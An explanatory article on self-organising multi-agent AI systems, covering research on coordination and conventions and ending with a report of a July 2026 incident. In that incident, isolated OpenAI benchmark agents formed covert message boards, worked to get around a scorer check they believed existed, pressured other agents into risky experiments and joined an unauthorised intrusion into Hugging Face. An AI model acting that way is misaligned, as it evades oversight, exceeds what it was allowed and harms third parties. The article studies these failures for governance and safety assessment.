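# Self-organising multi-agent AI systems: failure modes, governance and game-theoretic assessment

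## What self-organising AI agent systems are

A self-organising AI agent system is a group of AI agents whose roles, links or rules arise from their interaction rather than being assigned from outside. The agents are programs that run on large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Companies and individuals now let these programs read email, write code and spend money, and agents with different owners have begun to interact. A group of agents can fail even when every member works as intended, and it can be hard to govern because sometimes no person or firm has authority over the whole group.

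### Agents and principals

A language model on its own only turns text into more text. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government, describes two layers of software that turn a model into an agent. The harness runs a loop in which the model plans a step, the harness carries it out and returns the outcome, and the model plans again. The scaffold adds particular tools, memory and services. A prompt or workflow without this loop is not an agent, because the loop is what allows a program to try another approach when one fails.

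The AI Village, a public experiment running since April 2025, is one example. The software developer Simon Willison reported that the non-profit Sage built it and started with four agents that had a computer, a group chat and the goal of raising money for charity. Kozobarich, who followed the project as an outside observer, writes in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that it now has 27 agents running eight hours a day. At the start of a session, each agent receives a prompt with its identity, its tools, the current goal, recent chat and its own memory file, then takes a single action, such as a click or a chat message. The AI Village team explains that the server executes the action, takes a screenshot and sends it to the agent in a new prompt. After 40 actions, the agent writes down what it wants to keep in its memory file. When the file grows too long,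 the agent summarises it and continues from the summary. The agent relies on these notes in later sessions without checking them, so an error can remain after the evidence against it is lost.

An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. One principal can run many copies of the same agent, and each running copy counts as a separate agent because it has its own context. Ten agents may therefore be copies of one model with the same blind spots, so their agreement may not amount to ten independent opinions.

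Reid and colleagues say that an agent "plans" or "negotiates" when its outputs follow the pattern people associate with planning or negotiating, without implying anything about understanding or intent. This is the safest way to read such verbs when they describe any agent.

### Links, messages and traces

Reid and colleagues count a group of agents as a system only if the agents are linked. A link is any channel through which one agent affects what another does or knows. It can be unintended, as when two employees' assistants edit the same calendar. Once agent A's behaviour can depend on agent B's, testing each agent alone is not enough to predict how the pair will behave.

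Agents coordinate through two channels, one of which is direct messages to known recipients. Developers have written standards for this. The Information's *Panel Recap* of a 2025 industry discussion mentions Google Cloud's Agent2Agent (A2A) and Cisco's AGNTCY, which concern agents working with one another, alongside Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, which mainly connects agents to data sources.

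The other channel is the trace that an agent leaves in the shared environment, meaning the platforms, tools, registries and records through which agents affect one another. Coordination through traces is called stigmergy, a term the French zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé coined in 1959 to explain how termites build. One termite drops a pellet of soil, which prompts another to add to it, and a nest goes up with no termite directing the work. For software agents, the trace may be a file, a registry entry or an open issue on GitHub. The agent that finds it need not know who left it, and the two need never run at the same time. An investigator who reads only the messages between agents will miss this coordination.

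But a trace helps agents coordinate only if another agent uses it. Kozobarich describes TerraLingua, a study that placed agents in a simulated world where they could leave written artefacts. Information became more stable across agents and over time when agents read, changed and recombined the artefacts, while unused artefacts had little effect. In the AI Village, agents write onboarding guides but fail to point newcomers to them, and they record lessons that they later have to rediscover. The existence of agents' notes to one another is therefore weak evidence of coordination, and a later agent acting differently because of a note would be better evidence.

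### Self-organisation and its neighbours

In an orchestrated system, the opposite of a self-organising group, a designer or central coordinator fixes the agents' roles and order of work. Many real groups mix the two, so it helps to ask separately who decided the roles, the order of work and the rules.

A sharper test for self-organisation is hard to find. *Structures generated in a multiagent system performing information fusion* (2025) studies a peer-to-peer network in which agents form clusters by querying one another for data. It treats the clusters as self-organised because nobody can determine their form in advance, though it acknowledges that strict criteria are hard to define. Unpredictability seems a poor criterion, since a lottery result is also unpredictable but is not self-organised. Much of the unpredictability in this network likewise comes from chance, such as which agents happen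 to respond in time. An assessor learns more from how a pattern arose than from whether anyone could have predicted it.

Self-organisation differs from decentralisation, which concerns where control sits, though people often confuse the two. *Towards a Science of Collective AI* (2026) sorts the structures of agent groups into centralised, decentralised and hybrid, and a designer can prescribe any of them. For example, a ring of agents in which each passes its result to the next under a fixed rule has no centre, but it is still orchestrated. Agents can also form a centralised group through self-organisation, by settling on a leader themselves.

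Reid and colleagues define autonomy as how far a single agent decides and acts without human intervention. Highly autonomous agents in this sense do not necessarily self-organise, since an agent may work alone or in a team whose roles a manager wrote. The survey *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Hao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) instead uses "autonomy" to mean the absence of a central controller, which is closer to decentralisation. Readers comparing two assessments should check which meaning each one uses.

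Emergent behaviour is a pattern in the whole group that cannot be predicted by testing any one agent alone. Self-organisation usually produces some, but plenty of emergent behaviour involves no organisation. For example, if many trading agents respond to the same signal by selling at once, the market may crash, although the agents never divided any work or agreed on any rule. An orchestrated system can also surprise its designer, such as when one agent accepts another's small error as fact and the error grows in later work.

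### Three test cases

Reid and colleagues found that some companies use fixed pipelines of agents. In such a pipeline for customer questions, a router agent reads each question and passes it, with the full context, to a specialist agent. Often only one agent is active at a time. The designer chose the roles and their order, so the system is orchestrated, and the agents have little room to behave unexpectedly as a group.

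Some teams of agents organise only part of their own work. In *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, an experiment comparing coordination protocols, Dochkina (2026) fixed the order in which agents acted but let them choose their own roles. Eight agents came up with 5,006 distinct roles across the tasks. Calling this team simply "self-organising" would hide the fact that a human set the order.

The hardest case to classify is a group of unrelated agents that share a tool. For example, scheduling assistants with different principals might all use one booking service with limited capacity. If they all retry at once and overload it, their behaviour is emergent but not organised. If some assistants start to mark a slot in a public record before requesting it, and others begin to respect the marks, the group has started to organise itself around a rule that nobody assigned. This change has no sharp starting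 point. Reid and colleagues list as a risk factor that informal patterns become entrenched once enough agents follow them, so a classification that was right at launch can be wrong a few months later. Blocking direct messages between the agents does not reliably prevent this, because Reid and colleagues also count indirect links through a shared environment as a risk factor.

### The older lineage

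These ideas predate language models. In 1987 the computer scientist Craig Reynolds simulated lifelike flocks by giving each bird a few rules about its neighbours, and in the early 1990s Marco Dorigo turned the scent trails of ants into a method for finding short routes. Classical multi-agent research, a branch of computer science that grew up in the 1980s, focused more on explicit bargaining. Under the Contract Net protocol of 1980, for example, one program announces a task and others bid for it. Hao and colleagues describe these older systems as relying on rule-based logic and local policies. Agents that run on language models can say anything to one another, so their possible actions are open-ended and their conventions are much harder to list in advance. In some cases, researchers use terms from the study of human groups more broadly than the evidence supports. The textbook *Agentic Large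 Language Models* (2026) calls for critical examination of whether terms such as self-organisation and collective intelligence still hold when applied to these agents.

### What people run in late 2026

Most agent systems inside companies are orchestrated. Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups, and found two dominant patterns in mid-2026. Firms used agents internally for work that a person or a program can check, such as coding and research, and they put tightly limited agents in front of customers. Firms rarely connected agents deliberately. The main exception was coding tools, in which a lead agent starts worker agents and gives them parts of a task. The study covered only a selection of firms, and practice may have changed since. But its findings suggest that self-organisation in companies is more likely to start by accident, through a shared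 document or codebase, than by design.

Private users face fewer obstacles, because no risk department has to approve what they install. The best-known personal agent is OpenClaw, open-source software that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published in November 2025. It runs on the user's own machine, takes instructions through messaging apps and works with models from several companies. Its makers released version 2.0 on 30 August 2026, with code from 933 contributors by OpenClaw's count. They give everyday examples of its use, such as watching an inbox for school emails, or finding a receipt and answering a brother's message about it. The new version added "multiplayer" sessions, which bring more people into one agent's work but do not link agents to each other. Organisations have also adopted the software. The United Nations University's *From Laptop to Organization* describes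 a platform that gives each user a separate OpenClaw-based workspace behind a sign-in layer.

Personal agents can also interact on forums such as Moltbook, which opened in January 2026 and which Meta bought in March. By June, Moltbook listed almost 2.9 million registered agents and had linked about 207,000 of them to a verified human. The forum is poor evidence that agents organise themselves unprompted, because journalists found that people had directed or written many of the posts that spread most widely.

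Agents have also begun to handle money. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, is meant to let an agent pay on its user's behalf. Cosmos Institute's *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened* recounts a four-week residential experiment with 239 personal agents. Agents decided on their users' behalf how to spend a community treasury, and the money went to purchases including 3D-printer filament and a trauma-imaging study. They also worked on a constitution and debated in 469 public posts on a forum that the human participants had built. The organisers observed that agents serving individual users could still cause problems for the village as a whole. Among other failures, Cosmos Institute reports that the agents used up shared credits.

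The AI Village gives the closest public view of agents making their own arrangements. On 23 March 2026, its human organisers told the agents to contact outside agents and let them choose how. AI Digest's *Interact with other AI agents outside the Village!* (2026) records that within half an hour the agents had set up three public repositories with machine-readable contact files, listed themselves in agent directories and posted more than 20 invitations on outside projects. They called their contact point an "embassy". They held live conversations with more than 15 outside agents using A2A, although only about 30% of the agents they found in registries had a working address.

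A language model wrote that account, and the site carries a warning that it may contain errors. The agents themselves repeatedly reported GitHub issues that did not exist. The outside agent involved in one contact has confirmed it. *An Agent Found Me* (Bob, 2026), from that agent's blog, describes an approach by the Village's GPT-5.4 and a joint file that records both sides' lessons in a form that programs can search. The humans also did more than the word "embassy" suggests. In their opening message, they asked the agents "How can you make sure they can find you?" and assigned them to two separate chat rooms.

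Later habits seem to have come more from the agents themselves. While raising money for Doctors Without Borders, the Village began to publish the state of its campaign as a machine-readable file. Gemini 3.1 Pro (bot) (2026) announced this on a discussion forum, when the agents had raised $115 from three people. The agents also adopted a motto, "Verify the rails, not the custodians", meaning that donors should check the payment links and receipts and need not trust the agents. Kozobarich observed that this convention led the agents to put more effort into verification than into reaching donors.

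### The vocabulary of games

Running out of shared credits is an incentive problem, and game theory is the mathematics of such problems. A game is a situation in which each participant's result depends on the others' choices as well as its own. Hao and colleagues describe a game by its players, their strategies, their payoffs and the information each player has. A strategy is a course of action open to a player, and a payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for that player.

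In the capacity game, a simple example, two agents share a limited service, and each either restrains its use or takes as much as it can. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing only its own. It need not be a good outcome for anyone. If each agent does better by taking as much as it can, whatever the other does, then both will do so, and this is a Nash equilibrium because neither gains by restraining itself alone. If both would have done better by restraining themselves, the game is a social dilemma, in which each player gains by not cooperating, though all do better if all cooperate.

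These definitions assume that each player pursues the highest payoff available to it. A language model may not do so, and if an agent's instructions are a paragraph of English, the analyst has to judge what its payoffs are before doing any mathematics.

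## Measuring how far a group of agents organises itself

To measure self-organisation, an assessor can record which agents influence which, compare the group with the same agents working apart, and test whether the group's behaviour has structure that its members lack. Researchers have not agreed on a single score that combines these results. The results can also conflict, because a group may organise itself thoroughly and still do worse than one agent working alone.

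### Recording who influences whom

In an interaction graph, each agent is a point, and an arrow runs from one agent to another if the first can affect what the second does. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) uses these graphs to define the common designs for groups of agents. In a centralised group, an orchestrator exchanges messages with each worker, and the workers do not contact each other. In a decentralised group, every agent can contact every other. A hybrid group has an orchestrator and some links between workers. Independent agents have no links to each other, and a program simply collects their answers.

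These graphs show the links that a designer allowed. To find self-organisation, an assessor needs a second graph, built from logs, with an arrow only where one agent read something another had produced and then acted differently. What the agent read can be a message or a trace the other agent left behind. For example, if one scheduling assistant begins to avoid slots that another has marked, the assessor adds an arrow for that link, even though nobody designed it.

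Several numbers summarise a graph. Kim and colleagues count the messages between agents per reasoning turn. Dochkina measures hierarchy depth, the longest chain of agents that depend on one another. In groups of GPT-4.1-mini agents, the average depth was 1.22 on the simplest tasks and 1.56 on the hardest, but it dipped to 1.06 at the second of four difficulty levels. Dochkina interprets the rise as agents building deeper structures for harder work. But the change is small, and we cannot tell from depth who set up the chain, since a fixed pipeline of five agents is also deep.

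Counting roles has a similar weakness. Dochkina's count of distinct role names rose by only four when the group grew from 8 agents to 64. Two agents with different titles may also do the same work.

Influence is hard to infer from logs, because two agents may change their minds together only because both read the same document. Researchers can check an estimate of influence by testing whether it predicts new cases. *Physics of Agents* (Zou, 2026) studied more than 10,000 communities of agents that exchanged messages and revised their opinions on mathematics questions and political statements. It fitted a model in which each tie between agents pulls their opinions together or pushes them apart. Given only the starting opinions, the model predicted how individual agents would change, and it also worked on graphs outside the data used to fit it. This is good evidence that the fitted ties capture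 real influence, but it does not show how agents form new ties.

### Varying who decides the roles

To test the effect of letting agents arrange their own work, which a graph cannot show, Dochkina changed the coordination protocol and kept the agents, model and tasks the same. The experiment covered eight models, groups of 4 to 256 agents and eight protocols, four of which the paper reports in detail. Dochkina gives the total as about 25,000 task runs, but the paper's table adds up to about 20,810.

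The tasks were synthetic business problems, ranging from a security review in one domain to disputes between executives with conflicting interests. A separate language model graded each answer for accuracy, completeness, coherence and usefulness, which were combined into a score from 0.25 to 1. The scores below come from a pilot with eight GPT-4.1-mini agents on the two hardest levels of task.

| Protocol | How the agents work | Quality |
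|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | One agent analyses the task and gives every other agent a role. The others then work in parallel. | 0.640 |
| Sequential | Agents act in a fixed order. Each reads the finished work of all earlier agents, then picks a role and contributes, or stays out. | 0.724 |
| Broadcast | All agents announce an intended role at once. Each then reads the announcements and makes a final choice. | 0.510 |
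| Shared | All agents choose at once. They can see which roles agents took in earlier tasks, but not what the others are choosing now. | 0.503 |

Sequential scored 44% higher than Shared, the protocol with the most autonomy. Dochkina's other headline figure, a 14% advantage over Coordinator, comes from a later test with 16 Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents, in which Sequential scored 0.875 and Coordinator 0.767. Sequential also beat Coordinator by about 12% with DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5, so this advantage is better supported than the 44% figure, which comes from a single small model.

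Dochkina concludes that agents do best with a little imposed structure and freedom to choose their roles, but the protocols also differ in what the agents can see. Each agent in Sequential reads finished work before acting, whereas agents in Shared choose without seeing one another's choices and often duplicate one another. Coordinator's workers run in parallel, so they cannot build on each other's results either. Much of Sequential's advantage may come from this extra information. A cleaner test would keep the fixed order and compare chosen roles with assigned ones.

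Another of Dochkina's comparisons comes closer to isolating the effect of role choice, and the differences are smaller. In groups of eight, Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents scored 3.5% higher when they organised themselves than when they had fixed roles, while GLM-5 agents scored 9.6% lower. Dochkina infers that self-organisation helps only above some threshold of capability. This seems plausible, but two models are too few to locate a threshold, and GLM-5 gained from Sequential. Weaker models may do badly with complete freedom but still benefit from choosing roles in a fixed order.

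Dochkina also found no significant loss of quality as groups grew from 64 to 256 agents. About 45% of the agents in the largest groups chose to stay idle. These runs used the simplest tasks, on which scores were already around 0.96, which left little room for a difference to appear.

No humans graded the answers, and Dochkina acknowledges that a model acting as judge may favour long responses. The model rankings also changed between experiments. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.689 in groups of 32 with fixed roles, compared with 0.971 for GPT-4.1-mini, yet it ranked first of the three models in the main Sequential test. Dochkina interprets this as a sign that strong models benefit most from freedom, but the two experiments also differed in group size and tasks. The paper has one author, and another team should repeat the work before anyone designs a system around the percentages.

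### Comparing the group with agents working apart

Dochkina compares the four protocols with each other but not with one agent working alone on the same budget, so the results cannot show whether using a group was worthwhile. Kim and colleagues, by contrast, compared each type of group with a single agent. They ran 260 combinations of model, benchmark and design with the same tools, prompts and computing budget.

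The study's results for independent agents separate the effect of having several agents from the effect of letting them interact. On a set of financial analysis tasks, independent agents scored 57% higher than a single agent, and a centralised group scored 81% higher, so about 70% of the centralised group's gain came without any agent influencing another. In web browsing, independent agents did 35% worse than a single agent and decentralised groups did 9% better, so the gain depended on exchange between agents.

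In this baseline, the program that collects the independent agents' answers only joins them together, without comparing them or taking a vote. Some of the apparent benefit of interaction might disappear if the baseline combined the answers in a better way.

On a planning benchmark set in Minecraft, every type of group did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. Kim and colleagues examined the records to find out why. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted the item. A centralised group used up its budget on coordination that the task did not need, assigning one agent to research the recipe, another to check an inventory that all of them could already see, and a third to do the crafting.

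Across all the benchmarks, the average effect of using a group was close to zero. The best predictor of the effect was how well a single agent already did. Once a single agent solved more than about 45% of the tasks, adding agents was unlikely to help. In the version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), this threshold correctly predicted whether a group would help in 94% of validation cases from two benchmarks. Kim and colleagues call it a practical selection rule and do not claim that it is universal. If it holds, groups will stop helping on more and more tasks as models improve, at least under a fixed budget. In Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork*, the computer scientist Diyi Yang reports a similar problem with pairs of coding agents, the best of which lose nearly half their capability when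 they share work.

The amount of communication is a poor shortcut for judging a group. A statistical model with only the capability of the language model, the number of tools and the number of agents explained 36.0% of the variation in performance on held-out data. Adding the coordination measures, the single-agent score and their interactions raised this to just 37.3%. The study is strong evidence about when interaction is worthwhile, but its groups had at most four agents and the researchers fixed every design in advance, so it provides no evidence about whether agents would organise themselves well.

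### Testing for structure that no member has

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) uses information theory to measure whether the actions of a group's members fit together, which the group's score does not show. Information theory is the mathematics of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Its unit is the bit, the information in the result of one fair coin toss.

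Suppose an observer wants to predict some target from the actions of two agents. Information about the target is redundant if either agent's action provides it, and unique if only one particular agent's action does. It is synergistic if the observer can get it only by looking at both actions together. The total is the sum of these parts:

information from both agents = redundant + unique to agent 1 + unique to agent 2 + synergistic

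The standard example of synergy is a rule called XOR. Two agents each toss a fair coin and write down 0 or 1, and the target is 1 if the digits differ and 0 if they match. An observer who sees only one digit learns nothing about the target, because the other digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The two digits together determine the target. Each agent alone therefore provides 0 bits and the pair provides 1 bit, all of it synergistic. If both agents had instead written down the result of the same coin toss, and the target was that result, the 1 bit would be redundant.

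Riedl applied this to a guessing game. Ten agents each name a number from 0 to 50, and the sum of their guesses must equal a hidden number. The agents cannot communicate, do not know how many others there are, and learn only whether the sum was too high or too low. Identical agents usually fail. If all ten guess 13, the sum is 130, and if all ten guess 14, it is 140, so they can reach 137 only if some guess differently from the rest. For each pair of agents, Riedl calculated how much their current guesses together reveal about their next guesses that neither reveals alone.

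Short records can produce apparent synergy by chance, so Riedl compared each result with shuffled versions of the same data. If structure disappears under a shuffle, it must have depended on what that shuffle destroyed. One shuffle swaps guesses between agents within a round, which destroys any lasting difference between them. Another rearranges blocks of rounds, which breaks up coordination over time.

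The main experiment used GPT-4.1 and tested three prompts on 200 groups each. The plain prompt explained the game and recommended starting at the midpoint of the range, then halving the range. The persona prompt also gave each agent a character, such as a Serbian quantum engineer who likes classical music. The third prompt kept the personas and told agents to consider what others might guess and adjust their own guesses to complement the group.

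Success rates did not differ significantly between the prompts, but the groups coordinated in different ways. Personas made the agents more consistently different from one another, and the instruction to think about others increased this further. The current guesses of three agents predicted the group's next error better than chance only with that instruction. Synergy appeared under all three prompts, but the pairwise test was significant in 37% of plain groups, 44% of persona groups and only 18% of groups told to think about others, so a high synergy score does not necessarily mean good coordination. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, but groups with more of both did better. Riedl attributes this to agents contributing different things towards a shared aim.

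Some of these results depend on how the analyst handles the data. When Riedl sorted the guesses into three bins instead of two and compared the groups with simulated agents that halve the range, only the groups told to think about others still showed significant pairwise synergy. Riedl also tested whether the group's total error predicted its own future better than the individual guesses did. About 3.5% of groups passed at the 5% significance level, fewer than chance alone would normally produce, although the combined result across all groups was highly significant. The broad finding also held for Llama 3.1 70B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3, while the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B mostly failed at the game.

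Riedl's measure cannot show whether the agents or their designer created the structure it detects. A designer could program two agents to follow the XOR rule, and they would score highly without organising anything themselves. In the guessing game, nobody assigned the agents their roles, but the third prompt asked them to complement each other. The pairwise test also misses patterns that exist only among three or more agents. Riedl tested only one task. Synergy does not imply understanding, because very simple systems can also produce it, as Riedl notes.

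### Conventions that nobody set

Other experiments leave the choice of outcome entirely to the agents. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), agents play a naming game. The program picks two agents at random, and each chooses a letter from a list of ten. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they do not. Each agent can see its own last five rounds, but the prompt does not mention that it belongs to a population. The agents therefore have a reason to match their current partner, but no instruction to create a common rule.

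Even so, in populations of 24, agents running on three of the four models tested had all settled on the same letter by about round 15. Agents running on the older Llama 2 took longer. Populations of up to 200 agents also reached agreement. This agreement is a simple form of self-organisation, in which a different letter would have worked equally well.

Populations settled on some letters more often than others, even where single agents had no initial preference. A Llama 3.1 agent with no history, choosing between Q and M, picked each about half the time. But after two failed rounds in which it had played M and then Q, it chose M 85% of the time. After the same history with the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45% of the time. Differences like this accumulated over many rounds and moved whole populations towards M.

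Ashery and colleagues then tested how firmly a convention holds by adding agents that always used the other letter. The share of these agents needed to overturn the convention ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. A Llama 3.1 population abandoned the weaker letter even without such agents. An assessor therefore cannot assume that a convention will hold as long as dissenters stay below some standard fraction. The experiments paired agents at random and used one model per population, so a real network with mixed models could behave differently.

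Group size also affects the outcome, according to a follow-up paper in *PNAS* by Ashery, Aiello, Baronchelli and Romualdo Pastor-Satorras. Interaction can strengthen a preference that agents already have, create one where they had none, or lead a population to settle on the word its members disfavoured, according to a summary by NERDS (2026), a research group at the IT University of Copenhagen. Outcomes became more predictable as populations grew, until they were effectively certain. The population size at which this happened ranged from two agents to around ten thousand, depending on the combination of model and words. Results from a small trial may therefore not hold in a large deployment, which is one reason to monitor whole populations.

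Agents can also reach agreement without any reward. *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, *Science Advances*, 2026) studied groups of up to 1,000 agents choosing between two meaningless options. An earlier preprint, *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024), describes the procedure. Half the agents start with each option. The program repeatedly picks one agent, shows it the other agents' current choices and asks which option it wants to support. The prompt does not ask for agreement, and the agents have no memory of earlier rounds.

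For nearly every model, one formula described the probability P that an agent picks the first option:

P = ½ [1 + tanh(βm)]

Here m is the first option's share of the group minus the other option's share, and tanh is a function that rises smoothly from −1 to 1. De Marzo and colleagues call β the majority force, and it measures how strongly agents follow the majority. Suppose the group is split 60 to 40, so that m is 0.2. With β = 1, an agent picks the leading option about 60% of the time, which preserves the lead. With β = 3, it does so about 77% of the time, so the lead grows. Complete agreement within a reasonable time requires β to exceed about half the natural logarithm of the group's size, or roughly 3.5 for 1,000 agents.

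For most of the models, β fell as groups grew, which limited how large a group could reach agreement. The limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold at 1,000, the largest size tested. The cause of the decline is still unsettled. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) argues that these are limits of perception, because agents recognise a clear majority in a group of any size but miss a narrow one in a long list. De Marzo and colleagues, however, found no comparable decline when they gave models simple counting tasks, and attribute the effect to the social framing of the prompt.

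Newer models may not have such a limit. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) measured β for Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5 mini in groups of 20 to 500, and found that it stayed stable or rose slightly as the groups grew. An assessor should therefore measure β again for each new model, at the group size that will be deployed.

Agreement on an arbitrary option is also a very limited kind of organisation, since it involves no division of work. In *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026), De Marzo says the results show that "a basic ingredient is in place", but not that agents can work together on complex tasks. The same tendency to follow the majority can make agents adopt wrong answers, according to two follow-up studies described in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan,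 2026).

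## The Hugging Face incident: how isolated agents formed an organisation

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had set to work separately found one another and began to cooperate. Over five days they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents divided up complex work although nobody had asked them to cooperate, whereas agents in a naming game only have to agree on a letter. This is the best documented case of unplanned self-organisation.

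OpenAI published its own technical report on the incident on 26 August 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) appeared the same day. It was written by two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which works on AI safety.

### The evidence and its gaps

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, where they had a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, including each model's written reasoning. They traced nearly all of 100 randomly chosen messages back to the agents that wrote them, and estimate that their transcripts cover just over 90% of the activity on the board between 7 and 13 July.

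Their interpretation is less secure. The material was far too much for three people to read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident, do most of the analysis. It made errors that they did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They warn that it may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated. Message counts depend less on its judgement than explanations of why an agent acted do.

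OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. Agents had been using improvised message boards since May, and their activity inside OpenAI's own systems continued until 19 July, so the investigation missed both the start and the end of the incident. OpenAI also removed some details to protect its intellectual property, including the size of the agents' computing budgets. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where they note otherwise, none of the removed material was important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators affected some of their drafting decisions. The newsletter Platformer pointed out that no rule required OpenAI to publish this much.

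### The first request for help

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 cybersecurity tasks. In each task, an agent receives a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks from 7 July. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model trained for persistence, and nearly all the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

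Each agent had its own environment, but they all installed software through one internal service, where they could see traces of one another's requests. One agent, which called itself PHASEONE10841 after its task, had concluded that the task was impossible. On the evening of 8 July, it created a folder in the service's storage and used the folder's name to ask other agents for ideas.

Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages in the same way. After six hours, there were 76 agents and 1,953 messages. Other agents had started a different board about five hours before the first request, but it got far less use. The founder of the larger board did not know about the earlier one, so agents had come up with the idea at least twice in one day. Only a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents joined.

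### A successor and its assignments

About ten hours after the first request, a second agent with the same task found the board. It had a much larger computing budget, and it asked the founder for its notes. The founder sent a file of findings and unfinished projects so that the second agent could take over the research.

The founder also passed on a mistaken belief that the scorer would check the agents' transcripts and reject any flag obtained in an unintended way. The agents had inferred this from the paper describing the benchmark, but OpenAI was not running such a check. They had already worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task, and could have submitted it and passed. Instead, most of the group's work over the next two days went into getting around the nonexistent check.

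The successor soon began to delegate, sending hundreds of assignments to named agents. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent roughly 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Its share started closer to 20% and fell to about 5% by 11 July, as other coordinators became busier. These figures are rough because they combine two methods of deciding what counts as an assignment.

Agents that accepted an assignment often passed parts of it on to others. Of 30 agents chosen at random, nine had at some point received work that originated with the successor. The sample is small, so the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 50%. The group had a hierarchy but several coordinators, and most assignments came from agents other than the successor.

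Orders also made up a small share of the messages. Using text searches, Wijk and colleagues classed 3,810 messages as coordination, about 5% of those they could sort by type. More than 37,000 shared information or ideas, and about 19,000 were questions or requests. The searches relied mostly on how a message began, so they could have misclassified an assignment sent as a reply as information. Still, the agents seem to have used the board mainly to share findings.

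### Rules that nobody assigned

The agents developed rules for using shared resources. They used HOLD to tell others to leave something alone, VETO to block a proposal and STOP to call a halt. The agent in charge of a resource was its "owner". In one team, only the owner was supposed to write to a particular shared file. When the file disappeared and the owner did not respond, another agent hesitated to break the rule. It looked up how long a different agent had waited in an earlier case, announced a countdown, received no veto and uploaded its backup copy. The owner later returned and thanked it.

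Agents could also veto an action on ethical grounds. One agent considered emailing a researcher to ask for access to a private dataset, and first asked the board for consent. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the first agent dropped the idea. Both agents were already taking part in unauthorised activity, so the norm covered only some kinds of harm.

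Mailboxes became a convention among the agents over several days. On 9 July, an agent created a folder where others could leave it messages, but nobody used it. About five hours later another agent, apparently unaware of the first attempt, had the same idea because the main list had become too long. This time other agents replied, and one created a mailbox of its own. The next morning an agent inspected a third agent's mailbox, described it in its reasoning as a new convention and made one for itself, which is good evidence that the existing mailbox influenced it. By the end of 13 July, agents had sent 19,504 messages through mailboxes.

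Agents adopted another rule after one agent accidentally posted under another's name on 13 July. They began to attach cryptographic signatures to their messages, which let a reader check that a message came from the holder of a particular key. By the end of that day, 19 agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

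### Recruiters and volunteers

Some of the group's experiments could end the run of the agent that carried them out. A lone agent whose run ends this way learns nothing from the experiment, but a group can still learn from it if the result reaches the board. Wijk and colleagues therefore judge that the group reached some milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability could not have reached alone.

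The successor appointed recruiters to find agents that had little budget left and persuade them to volunteer. The recruiters could be insistent. When one agent tried to delay an experiment it had agreed to, another agent told it that it had no score to lose, that the result would save hundreds, and that it should honour its commitment. The reluctant agent concluded in its reasoning that "continuity and fairness says go". The investigators could not confirm that it went through with the experiment.

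Other agents were certainly harmed. One volunteered for a risky test and promised to report back, but never did. Its transcript ends just after the test, and within about ten minutes other agents were warning everyone not to repeat the test.

Many volunteers believed they had little to lose, because they had already seen their flag and expected the scorer to fail them. An agent with more at stake could refuse. The agent that had first proposed one type of experiment prepared its own version, estimated the risk to its score and removed it minutes before submitting its answer.

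Wijk and colleagues noticed little free-riding and only a few explicit trades of favours. Agents usually shared discoveries even when this did not help with their own task.

### The turn to Hugging Face

The attack grew out of the effort to understand the scorer. The founder had suggested looking for useful material on Hugging Face, and on 10 July another agent found a first opening and posted it to the board. Early on 11 July the same agent made a larger breakthrough, which others reproduced. An agent that had been working on another project announced this and set up a section of the board for the new effort.

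Participation then rose from about 20% of the agents on the board to over 90%. Wijk and colleagues also looked at the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and over 90% of these quickly joined it. Some may have taken part only briefly. By that afternoon, about 60% of the messages and files on the board concerned the attack, and agents had divided the work into "lanes". New coordinators directed the work, including the agent behind that afternoon's main advance. The successor sent some assignments but was not one of the main coordinators.

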